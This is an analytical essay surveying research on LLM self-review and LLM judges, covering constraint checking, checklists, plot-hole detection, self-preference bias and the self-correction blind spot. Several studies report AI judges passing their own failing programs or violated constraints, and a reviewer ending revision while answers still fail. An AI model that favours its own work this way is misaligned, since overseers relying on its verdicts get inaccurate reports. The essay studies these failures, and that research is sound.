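Errors in judging whether constraints were met caused by far the largest loss that a better reviewer could remove. Errors in finding the constraints mattered much less, which isn't surprising when an IFEval prompt contains only one or two. How the loss divides between the two depends on the order in which the list and the critic are replaced, because a correct list does little for a critic that can't use it. With the trained critic, the correct list added 4.1 points on IFEval instead of 2.2, though it added only 1.9 on RealInstruct. Nobody ran the strongest critic on Mistral's own lists, which would have shown how much a bad list lowers the score when the verdicts are good.

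The last row is about repair. On IFEval, Mistral received feedback from a program on which constraints it had broken, and about half of the prompts that had failed at the start still failed at the end. Some of those constraints may have been too hard for the model, or impossible to meet. The RealInstruct figure is less trustworthy because GPT-4-Turbo was both the critic and the grader, so an answer that satisfied the critic was almost bound to get a good mark, even where GPT-4-Turbo was wrong.

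GPT-4's verdicts on Mistral's answers were far from reliable, but they still added 8.1 points on IFEval. Newer models judge precise constraints much better, so Mistral's failure is poor evidence of how a current model would do with its own list of constraints.

### Stronger models and longer checklists

In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on 34 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. The 1,000 problems come from 11 fields and include essay questions from South Korean universities, questions from the California bar exam and mathematics problems. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes/no questions. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, and an answer passed only if it met every item. The models answered once and could then revise up to four times.

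The preprint *RefineBench* (2025) tested a very general form of review in its self-refinement condition. The models received no criteria. The prompt, which the paper prints in full, instructed them to stop if there was "absolutely nothing left to refine" and otherwise to keep improving their answers. In guided refinement, the models were told after each turn which checklist items their answers had failed. In an intermediate condition, two models received the whole checklist without being told which items their answers had failed.

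| Share of answers passing | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 29.5% | 4.7% |
| After general review | 31.3% | 4.6% |
| After review with the checklist, no verdicts | 75.8% | 48.2% |
| After review with the failed items named | 94.7% | 69.7% |

General review barely helped any model. Over the five turns, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points, DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest gain, at 2.6. When told which items it had failed, Claude Opus 4.1 went from 18.7% to 98.4%. With the same guidance, GPT-5 reached only 79.0% and the very large open model Llama-3.1-405B only 64.9%, so the results are more mixed than Lee and colleagues suggest when they describe most large models as close to perfect under guidance. Some models still fail to repair many violations even when told what they are.

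With the checklist but no verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro still had to judge its own answer, and its score rose from 31.3% to 75.8%. Adding the verdicts raised it another 18.9 points. In DeCRIM, by contrast, the list added little and the verdicts added a lot. One likely reason is that Gemini 2.5 Pro is a far better judge than Mistral 7B, so it can use a list without being given verdicts.

The checklists likely also helped by giving the model new information, since many of their items are not in the prompt. Models wrote most of the checklists from the problem and a reference answer, and the researchers then corrected them. An item may therefore include a step or point that the model never thought of, which may give away part of the answer. A model that misses such an item has not overlooked a stated constraint. A constraint such as a ban on hashtags is already in the prompt, so repeating it adds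 no information and can only direct the reviewer's attention. The 44.5-point gain from the checklist is therefore probably well above what a model would gain from a list of constraints it had already received.

Lee and colleagues also tried giving feedback on only half of the checklist items. The models fixed what the feedback covered but still did poorly on the rest. If this carries over to explicit constraints, a model that lists the theme, the tone and the target of the joke but leaves out the hashtag ban may check those three constraints carefully and still miss a hashtag in its output.

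On average, the models ended the review themselves between the third and fourth turns, when fewer than a third of even the best model's answers passed. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 70% less reasoning in later turns than in the first. In one probability problem that Lee and colleagues print, it tested alternatives in the first turn, but by the third it was mostly confirming that its solution was "logically consistent" and complete, and it left the answer unchanged.

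Law questions were the one partial exception, with Claude Opus 4.1 gaining 7.8 points from general review and Gemini 2.5 Pro gaining 5.0. Perhaps these models can produce the criteria examiners use for legal answers without being given them, but Lee and colleagues didn't test this.

### The same answers under a general and a specific question

Judge models that only grade give a cleaner comparison, because their scores don't depend on any rewriting.

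*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) contains conversations of up to ten turns that models from 2024 handled badly. In one group of 69, the user starts by setting a rule for the whole conversation. For example, an organiser of a children's film festival wants no films rated 15 or 18 in the UK. Six models each wrote the last reply in every conversation, and people judged whether each reply passed.

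The team then had GPT-4o and Claude grade the replies. The judge first read the whole conversation and a general description of what counts as passing or failing in that group, and it agreed with the human verdict on 44.4% of the replies. Agreement rose to 92.3% when the judge read only the final reply and answered one yes/no question that a person had written for that conversation. For a different group, one such question was whether any of the suggested desserts contained nuts.

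These figures limit what the detection rate could be. People passed about 29% of the replies and failed 71%. If the general judge passed every good reply, it caught only 22% of the bad ones, because 0.29 + 0.71 × 0.22 is about 0.44. Even if it failed every good reply, which is implausible, it caught no more than 62% of the bad ones. With the specific question, it must have caught at least 89% of them.

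Naming the constraint accounts for only part of this improvement. The judge given the specific question also didn't have to read the conversation, and the question writers kept to questions that current models could answer. Still, the general judge had been told that the test was about following earlier instructions. It lacked the particular instruction and a shorter text to check.

Wen and colleagues found an effect in the same direction with newer judges in *IF-RewardBench*. Scoring responses constraint by constraint gave better rankings than asking outright which of two responses followed the instruction better. Adding a system prompt or earlier turns made the outright comparison even harder. A preference for better-written responses can't explain the judges' worse rankings in outright comparisons, because a single model wrote all the responses to a given instruction, and annotators discarded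 pairs in which the less compliant response was better in style or writing quality.

A person usually won't be there to write the specific question, so the model has to write its own. In TICK, a method that Cook and colleagues published in 2024, a model writes a checklist for the task, marks its answer against the checklist and revises over several rounds. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) examined the marking step in such methods. GPT-4o wrote the checklists, and GPT-4o and seven smaller open models used them to judge other models' answers.

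Whether checklists helped depended on the task. On LLMBar, which tests whether a judge can pick which of two answers follows the instruction, six of eight judges did worst without a checklist. When the judges rated single answers from 1 to 5, checklists brought no consistent benefit. Furuhashi and colleagues also tried using a checklist only where a judge's repeated verdicts disagreed. This made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist type when judges compared pairs, but in none when they rated single answers.

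I expect the pairs to be the better guide to constraints. The ratings measure overall quality, and the human experts who gave them agreed only weakly with one another, so a judge could apply every checklist item correctly and still not match the ratings. No type of checklist was best in every case. Checklists with concrete items worked well for GPT-4o on both tasks, while some of the small models did better with other kinds.

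### Are general reviews at least good at coherence?

One argument for general review is that it catches contradictions and muddle that no list of constraints mentions. Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, had models summarise fairy tales and found more apparent contradictions in the summaries than in the originals. In one summary, by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a dragon falls into a year-long sleep and then chases a prince, because the summary leaves out the part where his brothers wake him.

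The main experiment measured how well models detect such plot holes. The researchers divided human-written stories into three acts. A model picked a fact from the first act and rewrote the story as if that fact were false. The researchers then joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts, and people confirmed that the result contradicted itself. The set of shorter stories contains 207 flawed and 207 untouched stories, so guessing is right half the time. The stories in a second set of 200 are almost four times as long on average.

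| Correct verdicts | Short stories (731 words on average) | Long stories (2,703 words on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 56% |
| o1, medium reasoning effort | 70% | 61% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 64% | 56% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 57% | 53% |

Nine English students who read a sample of the short stories also scored 76%. On the long stories, every model scored close to chance. Length may not be the only cause, since the long stories are all fairy tales, while the short ones also include myths, legends and historical fiction. More reasoning didn't help much, and o3-mini's score on the long stories fell from 53% at low effort to 45% at high effort.

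The errors included many false alarms. Models mistook a character's bluff for an inconsistency, miscounted who was still alive, and objected to magic in fairy tales. People rarely made such mistakes. They reported fewer false plot holes than the best models but missed more real ones, mostly by overlooking details.

These scores come from models from 2024 and early 2025 reading other people's stories, so they don't describe self-review by today's models. But a general review probably still requires a larger search than a constraint-by-constraint check. A plot hole is a contradiction between two passages, and the reader has to find both. A text of 100 sentences has 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs of sentences. Checking five listed constraints against the same text takes at most 500 comparisons of one constraint with one sentence, and checking a word count or a ban on hashtags takes far fewer. Sclar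 and colleagues also narrowed the search when they filtered out failed stories. They pointed a model to the altered lines and asked only whether those lines caused a contradiction, which they considered a much simpler problem. Even then, people accepted only about 70% of the stories they checked.

A full coherence check is the harder task in principle, but it doesn't involve the prompt, so there is no reason to expect it to catch constraint violations too.

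The replies in *MultiChallenge* also suggest that coherence and compliance do not always occur together, although they show how models write rather than how they review. One group of conversations tests self-coherence, which is whether a model stands by what it said earlier. In one conversation, a model explains that an e-reader must be registered after it connects to Wi-Fi. The user later suggests that, now the Wi-Fi is working, the only step left is to choose a book. A coherent model would mention the registration again, but most models agreed with the user.

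| Share of replies passing, human verdict | Keeping to an early instruction | Self-coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.6% | 45.5% |
| o1-preview | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 31.4% | 13.6% |
| Mistral Large | 21.4% | 20.5% |
| GPT-4o | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 12.9% | 25.0% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro was much better at keeping to an instruction than at staying consistent with its own earlier statements, and the reverse was true of Llama. These gaps are rough estimates because each group had only about 50 to 70 conversations. The absolute scores mean little, because Sirdeshmukh and colleagues kept only conversations on which at least three of the six models failed.

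### How a polished text gets through

A text can violate one constraint and still be good in most other ways. For example, a holiday post can be just as funny or mean with hashtags that the prompt prohibited. A model asked for its overall opinion of the post has to weigh that violation against everything the post does well, so it can reasonably answer "good." It doesn't have to weigh anything if it is asked only whether the post contains hashtags.

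Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) observed something like this weighing in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*. They put known faults into GPT-4-Turbo's answers and checked whether five judge models lowered their scores. On average, even the best judges and prompts missed more than half of the faults. In some cases the judge described the fault correctly in its explanation but gave the same score anyway, so the score alone didn't show that the judge had detected the fault.

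Polish can also mislead a judge more directly. *LLMBar*, the set that Furuhashi and colleagues used, comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023). Its adversarial part pairs an answer that follows the instruction with one that doesn't but looks better. Some of these pairs combine a weaker model's answer to the real instruction with a stronger model's answer to a similar but different one. Judges based on ChatGPT, Llama 2 and Falcon chose the wrong answer more than half the time. GPT-4 did better but remained well behind human experts. These are old judges, and the pairs were designed to fool them, but mistaking polish for compliance is the weakness that matters in a general review.

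In two DeCRIM experiments, general quality was also a misleading measure of whether the review had improved compliance with constraints. A separate judge model, Prometheus 2, compared the general quality of the answers DeCRIM had changed with that of their first versions. When Mistral performed every step on RealInstruct, the judge preferred the rewritten answer in 36.7% of cases and the original in 22.4%, although slightly fewer answers met all their constraints after the rewriting. On IFEval with the strongest critic, compliance rose by 20.3 points, but the judge preferred the original more often, by 30.6% to 20.4%.

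### The missing experiment

No study seems to have planted both writing faults and breaches of instructions in the same texts, then reviewed those texts both generally and constraint by constraint. Doddapaneni and colleagues come closest. They created 528 faults in long-form writing, such as a muddled order of events or an inconsistent tone, and 379 breaches of instructions, such as a wrong format or doing less than the user asked. But the two kinds of fault are in different answers to different prompts, so a difference in detection could come from the texts rather than from the kind of fault.

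A better test would start with drafts that a current model wrote for prompts with several constraints that a program can check. Some drafts will contain natural violations and others none. Into half of each group, the researchers would insert a contradiction, confirmed by human readers, that leaves the constraints untouched. This gives four kinds of draft: clean, only non-compliant, only incoherent, and both. The same model would then review every draft under four prompts:

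1. Is this text good, and does it hold together?
2. Does this text follow the instructions?
3. List the constraints in the request, then give a verdict on each.
4. Here are the constraints. Give a verdict on each.

The model should report faults without rewriting anything, and it should have the same limit on reasoning in both kinds of review. Otherwise, one kind might catch more violations only because it was longer. The researchers would count a violation as detected only if the model names it in its report, and they would record false alarms on drafts that contain no violations.

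Comparing the first two prompts would show whether merely mentioning the instructions is enough. Any further gain from the third would come from checking them one by one. If the fourth did better still, the model's own lists must be leaving constraints out or garbling them. If detection stayed low even with the correct list, as it did for Mistral 7B, the model can't judge the constraints, and no wording of the review prompt will help much. The drafts with both faults would also show whether finding a contradiction makes a reviewer more likely to stop before it reaches the violation.

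The test would need about 360 violations per review prompt to distinguish a detection rate of 60% from one of 70%, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. It would need somewhat fewer if every prompt were run on the same drafts. If the model breaks 8% of its constraints, getting 360 violations would take drafts with about 4,500 constraints in all.

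## Whether a model misses more in text it wrote itself

Most of the judges discussed so far read text that other models had written. In self-review, a model reads its own text, and many people suspect that this makes it a worse reviewer. This suspicion covers three separate questions: whether a model rates its own text too highly, whether it overlooks its own errors, and whether it refuses valid corrections. A model that has put forbidden hashtags in a post might notice them and still call the post excellent, or it might overlook them but delete them when the user complains.

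Direct tests with explicit constraints have found that a model is at a small disadvantage, or none, when it reviews its own text. Large effects come from tests on code or tests in which nobody asks the model to review anything.

### Self-preference in judges

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own output more than the output deserves. Earlier studies found it when judges compared two answers or scored a single answer. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether it also affects yes/no verdicts on single constraints. Twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered the IFEval prompts. Each model then judged the answers of all twelve, one constraint at a time. The judge's prompt included the request, the answer and the constraint, but did not identify who had written the answer.

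Pombal and colleagues looked at the constraints that an answer had violated and calculated the share that the judge wrongly passed. This miss rate is 1 minus the detection rate. They then compared it across authors:

self-preference ratio = miss rate on the judge's own answers / average miss rate on answers by models from other families

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. If a judge has a ratio of 1.3 and misses 20% of the violations in unrelated models' answers, it misses 26% of the violations in its own.

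The researchers repeated the experiment with LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The judge had to predict whether a program would pass a given test. The table shows the ratios for the largest judge in each of the five model families, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Judge | IFEval constraints | Program tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) | 0.83 (0.62–1.07) |
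| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 (0.98–1.27) | 1.34 (1.30–1.38) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 (1.02–1.14) | 1.03 (0.97–1.08) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) |

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two, Qwen3-235B and Gemma 3 27B. The interval for GPT-5 is very wide, probably because it broke few constraints, leaving few violations to judge. There seems to be some self-preference, but for most models it is small or hard to measure.

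The effect on code was much larger, and eight of the 12 ratios were significantly above 1. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass a failing program if it had written the program itself. A strong model's bugs may be subtler, in which case any judge would miss more of them. To account for this, Pombal and colleagues compared only programs that were about equally hard to judge. GPT-5's ratio fell, but it was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty groups.

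Repeated misreadings could explain this result without any bias in GPT-5 toward its own work. A model that misreads a programming problem when writing a program will probably misread it again when judging that program, and so predict that the faulty program will pass. A ban on hashtags is hard to misread, which may be why the ratios on IFEval are so much closer to 1. If this explanation is right, self-review should be weakest on constraints with unclear wording.

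Reasoning didn't remove the effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no self-preference on IFEval in its default setting, but its ratio was between 1.55 and 1.63 at low, medium and high reasoning effort, all significantly above 1. Its overall accuracy rose from 84% to 92% with reasoning. The ratio can rise even as accuracy improves, because it goes up whenever a judge improves more on other models' violations than on its own. Turning reasoning off to get a lower ratio would be a mistake.

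Judging one constraint at a time also produced slightly more self-preference than judging the whole list at once, though Pombal and colleagues compared the two only with open models. They suggest that a narrow question makes it easier for a judge to explain away a failure.

### Noticing an error in one's own output

The best-known evidence that models overlook their own errors comes from *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025), which places the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. In a simple example from the paper, the question of what 1 + 1 makes is followed by the statement that the answer is 3. When the statement is in the user's message, the model starts a new reply and politely corrects the user, but when it is in the model's reply, the model has to continue from a mistake it appears to have made, and it ends the reply without correcting it.

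Tsui measured how often the model still reached the right final answer and defined the "blind spot" as:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

For example, a model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. Anthropic's closed models Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4 had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%.

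When Tsui appended "Wait" after the error, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average. "Wait" contains no information about what is wrong, so the models must already have been able to correct many of these errors. "But" and "However" also helped, though less.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In the ordinary instruction datasets Tsui examined, the typical example contains no correction words such as "Wait" or "Hold on". In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contains between 30 and 170 of them. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of those datasets reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better on errors in their own replies, so the 64.5% figure doesn't apply to them.

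The benchmark contained no constraint violations. Its simplest errors were slightly wrong or reversed answers to trivial questions. Others were reasoning errors that GPT-4.1 had inserted into solutions to school mathematics problems, or errors that models had made themselves when solving harder ones. Tsui also tested logical deduction and object tracking, where the average blind spot was 62.8%.

A model can correct a wrong sum by adding more text. If it writes "Wait, the answer is 2", the final answer is correct. Adding text can also supply a missing closing phrase, but it can't remove a banned hashtag, and it makes a text that is over its word limit even longer. To fix those violations, the model has to rewrite the text.

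The benchmark also doesn't test review, because nobody asks the model to check its reply, as they normally would in self-review. Moving the error from the user's message to the model's reply also changes both who appears to have written it and its position in the conversation. Tsui therefore limits the conclusion to conversational role and makes no claim about authorship.

The figure for natural errors is much smaller. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as if they came from the user. The models then caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. It is unclear why they missed the rest, since they may not have known the right answer. A model is less likely to lack the knowledge it needs to notice a banned hashtag, so the share might be higher for constraint violations, but Tsui didn't test them.

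Other studies suggest that models do catch some of their own errors when they revise. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) compared how often models changed wrong answers with how often they changed right ones. On objective questions, they changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, depending on the model. On a subjective rating task, the ratio was only about 0.9 to 1.6. If the same holds for constraints, models should catch a broken word limit in their own text more readily than a lapse in tone.

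In *Coding Triangle* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 judged programs written by people and by itself. Its accuracy on human programs fell steadily as the problems got harder, but its accuracy on its own programs rose again on the hardest problems. The researchers conclude that the model can still recognise its own mistakes. But if nearly all of its programs for those problems are wrong, it can score well by rejecting them all.

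Detection and correction also need to be measured separately. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but corrected 26.8%, while Claude detected 10.1% and corrected 29.1%. Claude corrected more errors than it detected, so it must have fixed some by solving the problem again without flagging them. Tsui measured the blind spot by counting correct final answers, so it reflects both detection and correction.

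Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, tampered with the replies of 19 open models as they were writing them, replacing every "the" with an unrelated word. The models remarked on the odd word in 1% to 46% of replies. One model, whose "the" had been replaced with "canoe", wrote "Canoeberra" when describing the capital of Australia, then corrected itself to "Canberra". Others blamed a typo in the user's question or apologised for a slip. Cetoli didn't show the models the same tampering in someone else's text, so the models may be poor at commenting on odd words in any text.

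### A mathematical account of the blind spot

In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) offer a theory of why the blind spot exists. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's internal state, h, and ask whether it grows or fades as the model keeps writing. The matrix Jₜ = ∂hₜ/∂hₜ₋₁ describes how one step affects the next, and the product of these matrices, F, describes the effect over T steps. The spectral radius of F, ρ, is the size of its largest eigenvalue. Roughly, a disturbance dies out under repeated application of F if ρ is below 1, and persists or grows otherwise. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1.

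They argue that an error in a model's own output persists in the model's internal state and distorts its judgement, while an error from outside arrives as ordinary input text. This doesn't match Tsui's experiment, where Tsui inserted the error as text in both conditions.

The explanation of "Wait" has a more basic problem. Petrova and Vejsiu give each correction word a sensitivity κ between 0 and 1, which measures how strongly it shifts the internal state. According to their theorem, the word triggers self-correction only if κ is greater than (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), but the calculation in their proof requires κ to be less than that value. The theory also predicts a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1, where the stated threshold is zero or negative, so any word with κ above zero would remove the blind spot.

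Petrova and Vejsiu report a root-mean-square error of 3.2% between their predicted and measured blind-spot rates in tests on four model backbones and an image generator. A close fit would be interesting, but it wouldn't fix the proof, so the theory is best treated as a conjecture for now. It also makes no prediction about constraint violations in particular.

### Accepting a correction

A reviewer may notice a violation and still leave the text unchanged. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested whether models resist valid corrections to their own drafts.

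The researchers used IFEval constraints whose violations can be fixed with a single small edit, such as including a postscript, avoiding commas or using a required word. Four mid-tier models wrote drafts: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers kept the drafts that IFEval's checker program marked as violating a constraint. For each draft, they chose a single edit that, according to the checker, fixed a violation without causing another.

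The model that wrote the draft then decided, in the same conversation, whether to accept the edit. A model from a different family made the same decision in a new conversation, where it saw the task, the draft and the edit. Each reviewer decided three times. Neither was told that a program had confirmed the fix.

| Author of the draft | Drafts | Rejected by the author | Rejected by a fresh model | Gap (points) |
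|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34 | 13.7% | 8.8% | +4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19 | 17.5% | 15.8% | +1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19 | 15.8% | 29.8% | −14.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13 | 15.4% | 43.6% | −28.2 |
| All | 85 | 15.3% | 20.4% | −5.1 |

Over all 85 comparisons, models that wrote the text rejected valid fixes slightly less often than fresh models did. The 95% interval for the gap is −12.9 to +2.7 points, so the data are compatible with no difference.

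The pooled interval suggests that models are unlikely to reject more fixes to their own text than fresh reviewers do, but differences among the fresh reviewers complicate the comparison. The models that wrote the text all rejected between 14% and 18% of the fixes, while fresh reviewers rejected between 9% and 44%. Guey and Bougault attribute most of the apparent differences between families to how strict the comparison models were. For GPT-4o-mini, the interval reaches +14.7 points, so it could still be moderately more likely to reject fixes to its own text. A cleaner test would compare each model that wrote the text with a new session of the same model.

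The authors' stated reasons for rejecting fixes show little sign of attachment to their own wording. GPT-4o-mini classified the reasons for the 39 rejections and found an objection to the fix itself in 38. In one case, the stated reason was that the edit included the required name but broke a limerick's rhyme scheme. The checker would have passed that edit because it tests only the listed constraints, so some of these rejections may have been reasonable.

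The experiment did not test detection, because the reviewer was given the fix. An edit that deletes a comma shows where the problem is, and the reviewer only has to agree. A model could accept every such edit and still approve the same draft if nobody pointed out the comma. The results make it less likely that self-review fails because models favor their own text, at least for small, checkable edits by models of this class. It may still fail because the reviewer doesn't find the violation.

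### Starting a new session

If seeing the production history makes a reviewer too lenient on the draft, a simple remedy is to have the same model review the draft in a new conversation. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6. The model produced 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Five errors were then planted in each, 150 in all. One error made a business-day calculator count Saturdays as working days, and another credited a protocol to the wrong company.

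Claude reviewed the artifacts in four ways, and a matching program determined which planted errors each review had found. The figures below are averages over individual reviews, so you can't calculate F1 from the other two columns.

| Type of review | Precision | Detection rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, artifact only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, first review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
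| Fresh session, artifact and request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The fresh, artifact-only review beat only one alternative by a statistically significant margin, a second review in the same session (p = 0.004). Its 1.5-point lead over a single same-session review could easily be chance (p = 0.26), and the same-session review found slightly more of the errors. The comparison with the fresh reviewer that saw the request was closer to significance (p = 0.057).

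These figures come from a revised version of the paper. In the first version, Song claimed that the fresh, artifact-only review beat all three alternatives and that the ranking held in all three runs. Song has withdrawn both claims. The artifact-only review came first only in the first run, with an F1 of 37.2%, and then fell to 25.0% and 23.7%. The original significance tests used only the first run.

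Another problem is that Song had the reviews transcribed into data files and kept no raw model output. For one run of the same-session review, 92% of the descriptions of findings appear word for word in the script that wrote those files, so Song can't confirm that they are genuine output. The revised results exclude that run, and in them the artifact-only review is significantly better only than a second same-session review. With the run included, it is also significantly better than a single same-session review and the fresh reviewer that saw the request. Song regards the remaining records as unverified and describes the reports as single-author preprints that have not been peer reviewed.

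Even with perfect records, the comparison would not isolate the effect of reviewing in the same session, because the artifact-only reviewer lacks the request as well as the production history. Many of its reviews were also in English, while the same-session reviews were in Korean. English could help the artifact-only reviewer if Claude reasons better in it, or hurt it because the matching program compares the reviewer's words with Korean descriptions.

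The low scores partly reflect the scoring method. The program counts a genuine defect as a false alarm if it wasn't one of the planted errors, and it can credit a review just for naming the right line. Claude also hadn't made the planted errors itself while writing, so the experiment is an imperfect test of whether models overlook their own mistakes. The results still support the modest recommendation that if a draft is going to get a second review, it is better to do it in a new session.

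### Reviewers from other models

A fresh session of the same model has no memory of writing the draft, but it has the same training and may misread the same things. A follow-up paper, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 30 artifacts. The table leaves out 14 failed sessions.

| Reviewer in a fresh session | F1 with the request | F1 without the request |
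|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.8% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0% | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.8% | 28.6% |

GPT-5.4 scored highest, but its lead over Claude's artifact-only review was not significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than Claude did in an ordinary same-session review (27.1%), so using a different model as the reviewer is evidently not enough if that model is weaker.

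The stronger result is that one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh Claude reviews found 64 (42.7%), a significant difference (p = 0.006). This comparison can't show whether GPT-5.4 helped because it was different from Claude or because it was a better reviewer. On the 29 artifacts for which all the sessions had worked, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could be due to chance.

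The two models' misses were not independent either. In the runs used for the mixed pair, Claude found 37.3% of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 42.7%. If finding an error were independent between them, we would expect the pair to find

0.373 + 0.427 − 0.373 × 0.427 = 0.641

or about 64%. The observed 56.7% is lower, probably because some errors are hard for any model. A second reviewer also adds its own false alarms. In 136 cases, a reviewer from another developer apparently flagged a feature or tool as non-existent because it didn't know about it, according to a keyword search that Song didn't validate.

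Pombal and colleagues found that judges from five model families also tended to pass the same constraint violations. On the few IFEval constraints that all 12 models had broken, the judges agreed more than chance would predict. A majority vote among the five reduced GPT-5's self-preference ratio on program tests from 20.15 to 4.18. On IFEval, where there was less self-preference to correct, the vote lowered most of the ratios, but none of the changes was significant.

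Developers are starting to build separate reviewers into their products. Song notes that OpenAI released tools in 2026 for cross-model review inside AI coding assistants. The release shows that developers expect such reviews to be useful, but it is not evidence that cross-model review catches more constraint violations than self-review.

### A reviewer that never sees the request

Song's fresh-session method deliberately withholds the request from the reviewer, which is a serious flaw for checking explicit constraints. If one user bans hashtags and another doesn't, a reviewer that sees only the post can't tell whether hashtags were banned. A stronger model can't solve this, because it still wouldn't have the request.

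Such a reviewer can still find contradictions, false statements and code that won't run, the kinds of error Song planted. The table gives the detection rate for each kind, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the reviewer in the first four rows.

| Reviewer | Wrong facts | Contradictions | Unsuited to setting | Misleads the reader | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, artifact only | 48% | 37% | 13% | 19% | 19% |
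| Same session, first review | 50% | 35% | 18% | 18% | 20% |
| Fresh session, artifact and request | 41% | 31% | 9% | 14% | 13% |
| Same session, second review | 40% | 31% | 16% | 12% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4, artifact and request | 58% | 53% | 26% | 34% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, artifact and request | 48% | 38% | 9% | 16% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, artifact and request | 35% | 33% | 9% | 7% | 17% |

(Song's follow-up describes the fourth category as "recoverability gaps", although the planted errors are the same.)

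No column measures constraint violations. Omissions come closest, because a request may specify what the text has to contain. Every reviewer found about a fifth of the omissions or fewer. Wrong facts were the easiest to find in every condition. A reviewer can often recognise a wrong fact from general knowledge, but to notice an omission it needs some idea of what the text should have contained.

Claude and both Gemini models scored higher when they reviewed the text without seeing the request, though Song didn't test the Gemini differences for significance, and the size of Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain depends on how failed sessions are scored. Song suggests that a reviewer without the requirements has to judge the text on its own merits, and so notices faults that a comparison with the request would miss. That may be true of contradictions and false statements. But the instructions for the fresh,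 artifact-only review covered accuracy, consistency, suitability, likely misunderstandings and completeness, not whether the text met the user's constraints. Most of the planted errors were also visible without the request, so the scores don't measure how much the request would help a reviewer looking for violations.

A fresh session for checking constraints should leave out the earlier drafts and discussion but keep the request, or at least a full list of its constraints. Pombal and colleagues gave their IFEval judges this information, and even the least accurate of the 12 judged 81% of the constraints correctly. If the user banned hashtags in the first message and asked for the post in the tenth, copying only the tenth message into the new session leaves the ban out of the review.

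## Models that can restate a constraint and still break it

In an experiment with models from 2026, the models could repeat nearly every constraint on request, but their proposals still broke some of them. Reminders helped only some models. This counts against forgetting as the explanation when a reviewer in the original conversation, which still has the hashtag ban in its context, approves a post with hashtags.

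### The DriftBench experiment

In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) built the DriftBench experiment from 38 research briefs. Each brief has an objective, five to eight hard constraints and three to five banned moves. One brief is for a study of whether vaccine hesitancy predicts measles outbreaks in US counties, excluding those with fewer than 10,000 residents.

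Seven models worked on every brief, twice in each of four conditions:

- **Single-shot.** The model writes one proposal.
- **Neutral.** The user replies "Continue." in turns 2 to 5 and asks for a final proposal in turn 6.
- **Pressure.** In turns 2 to 5 the user asks for improvements, such as making the idea more novel or adding one more component. Turn 6 again asks for a final proposal.
- **Checkpointed.** The user applies the same pressure, but after turns 2 and 4 the model has to go back to the brief in a structured reflection.

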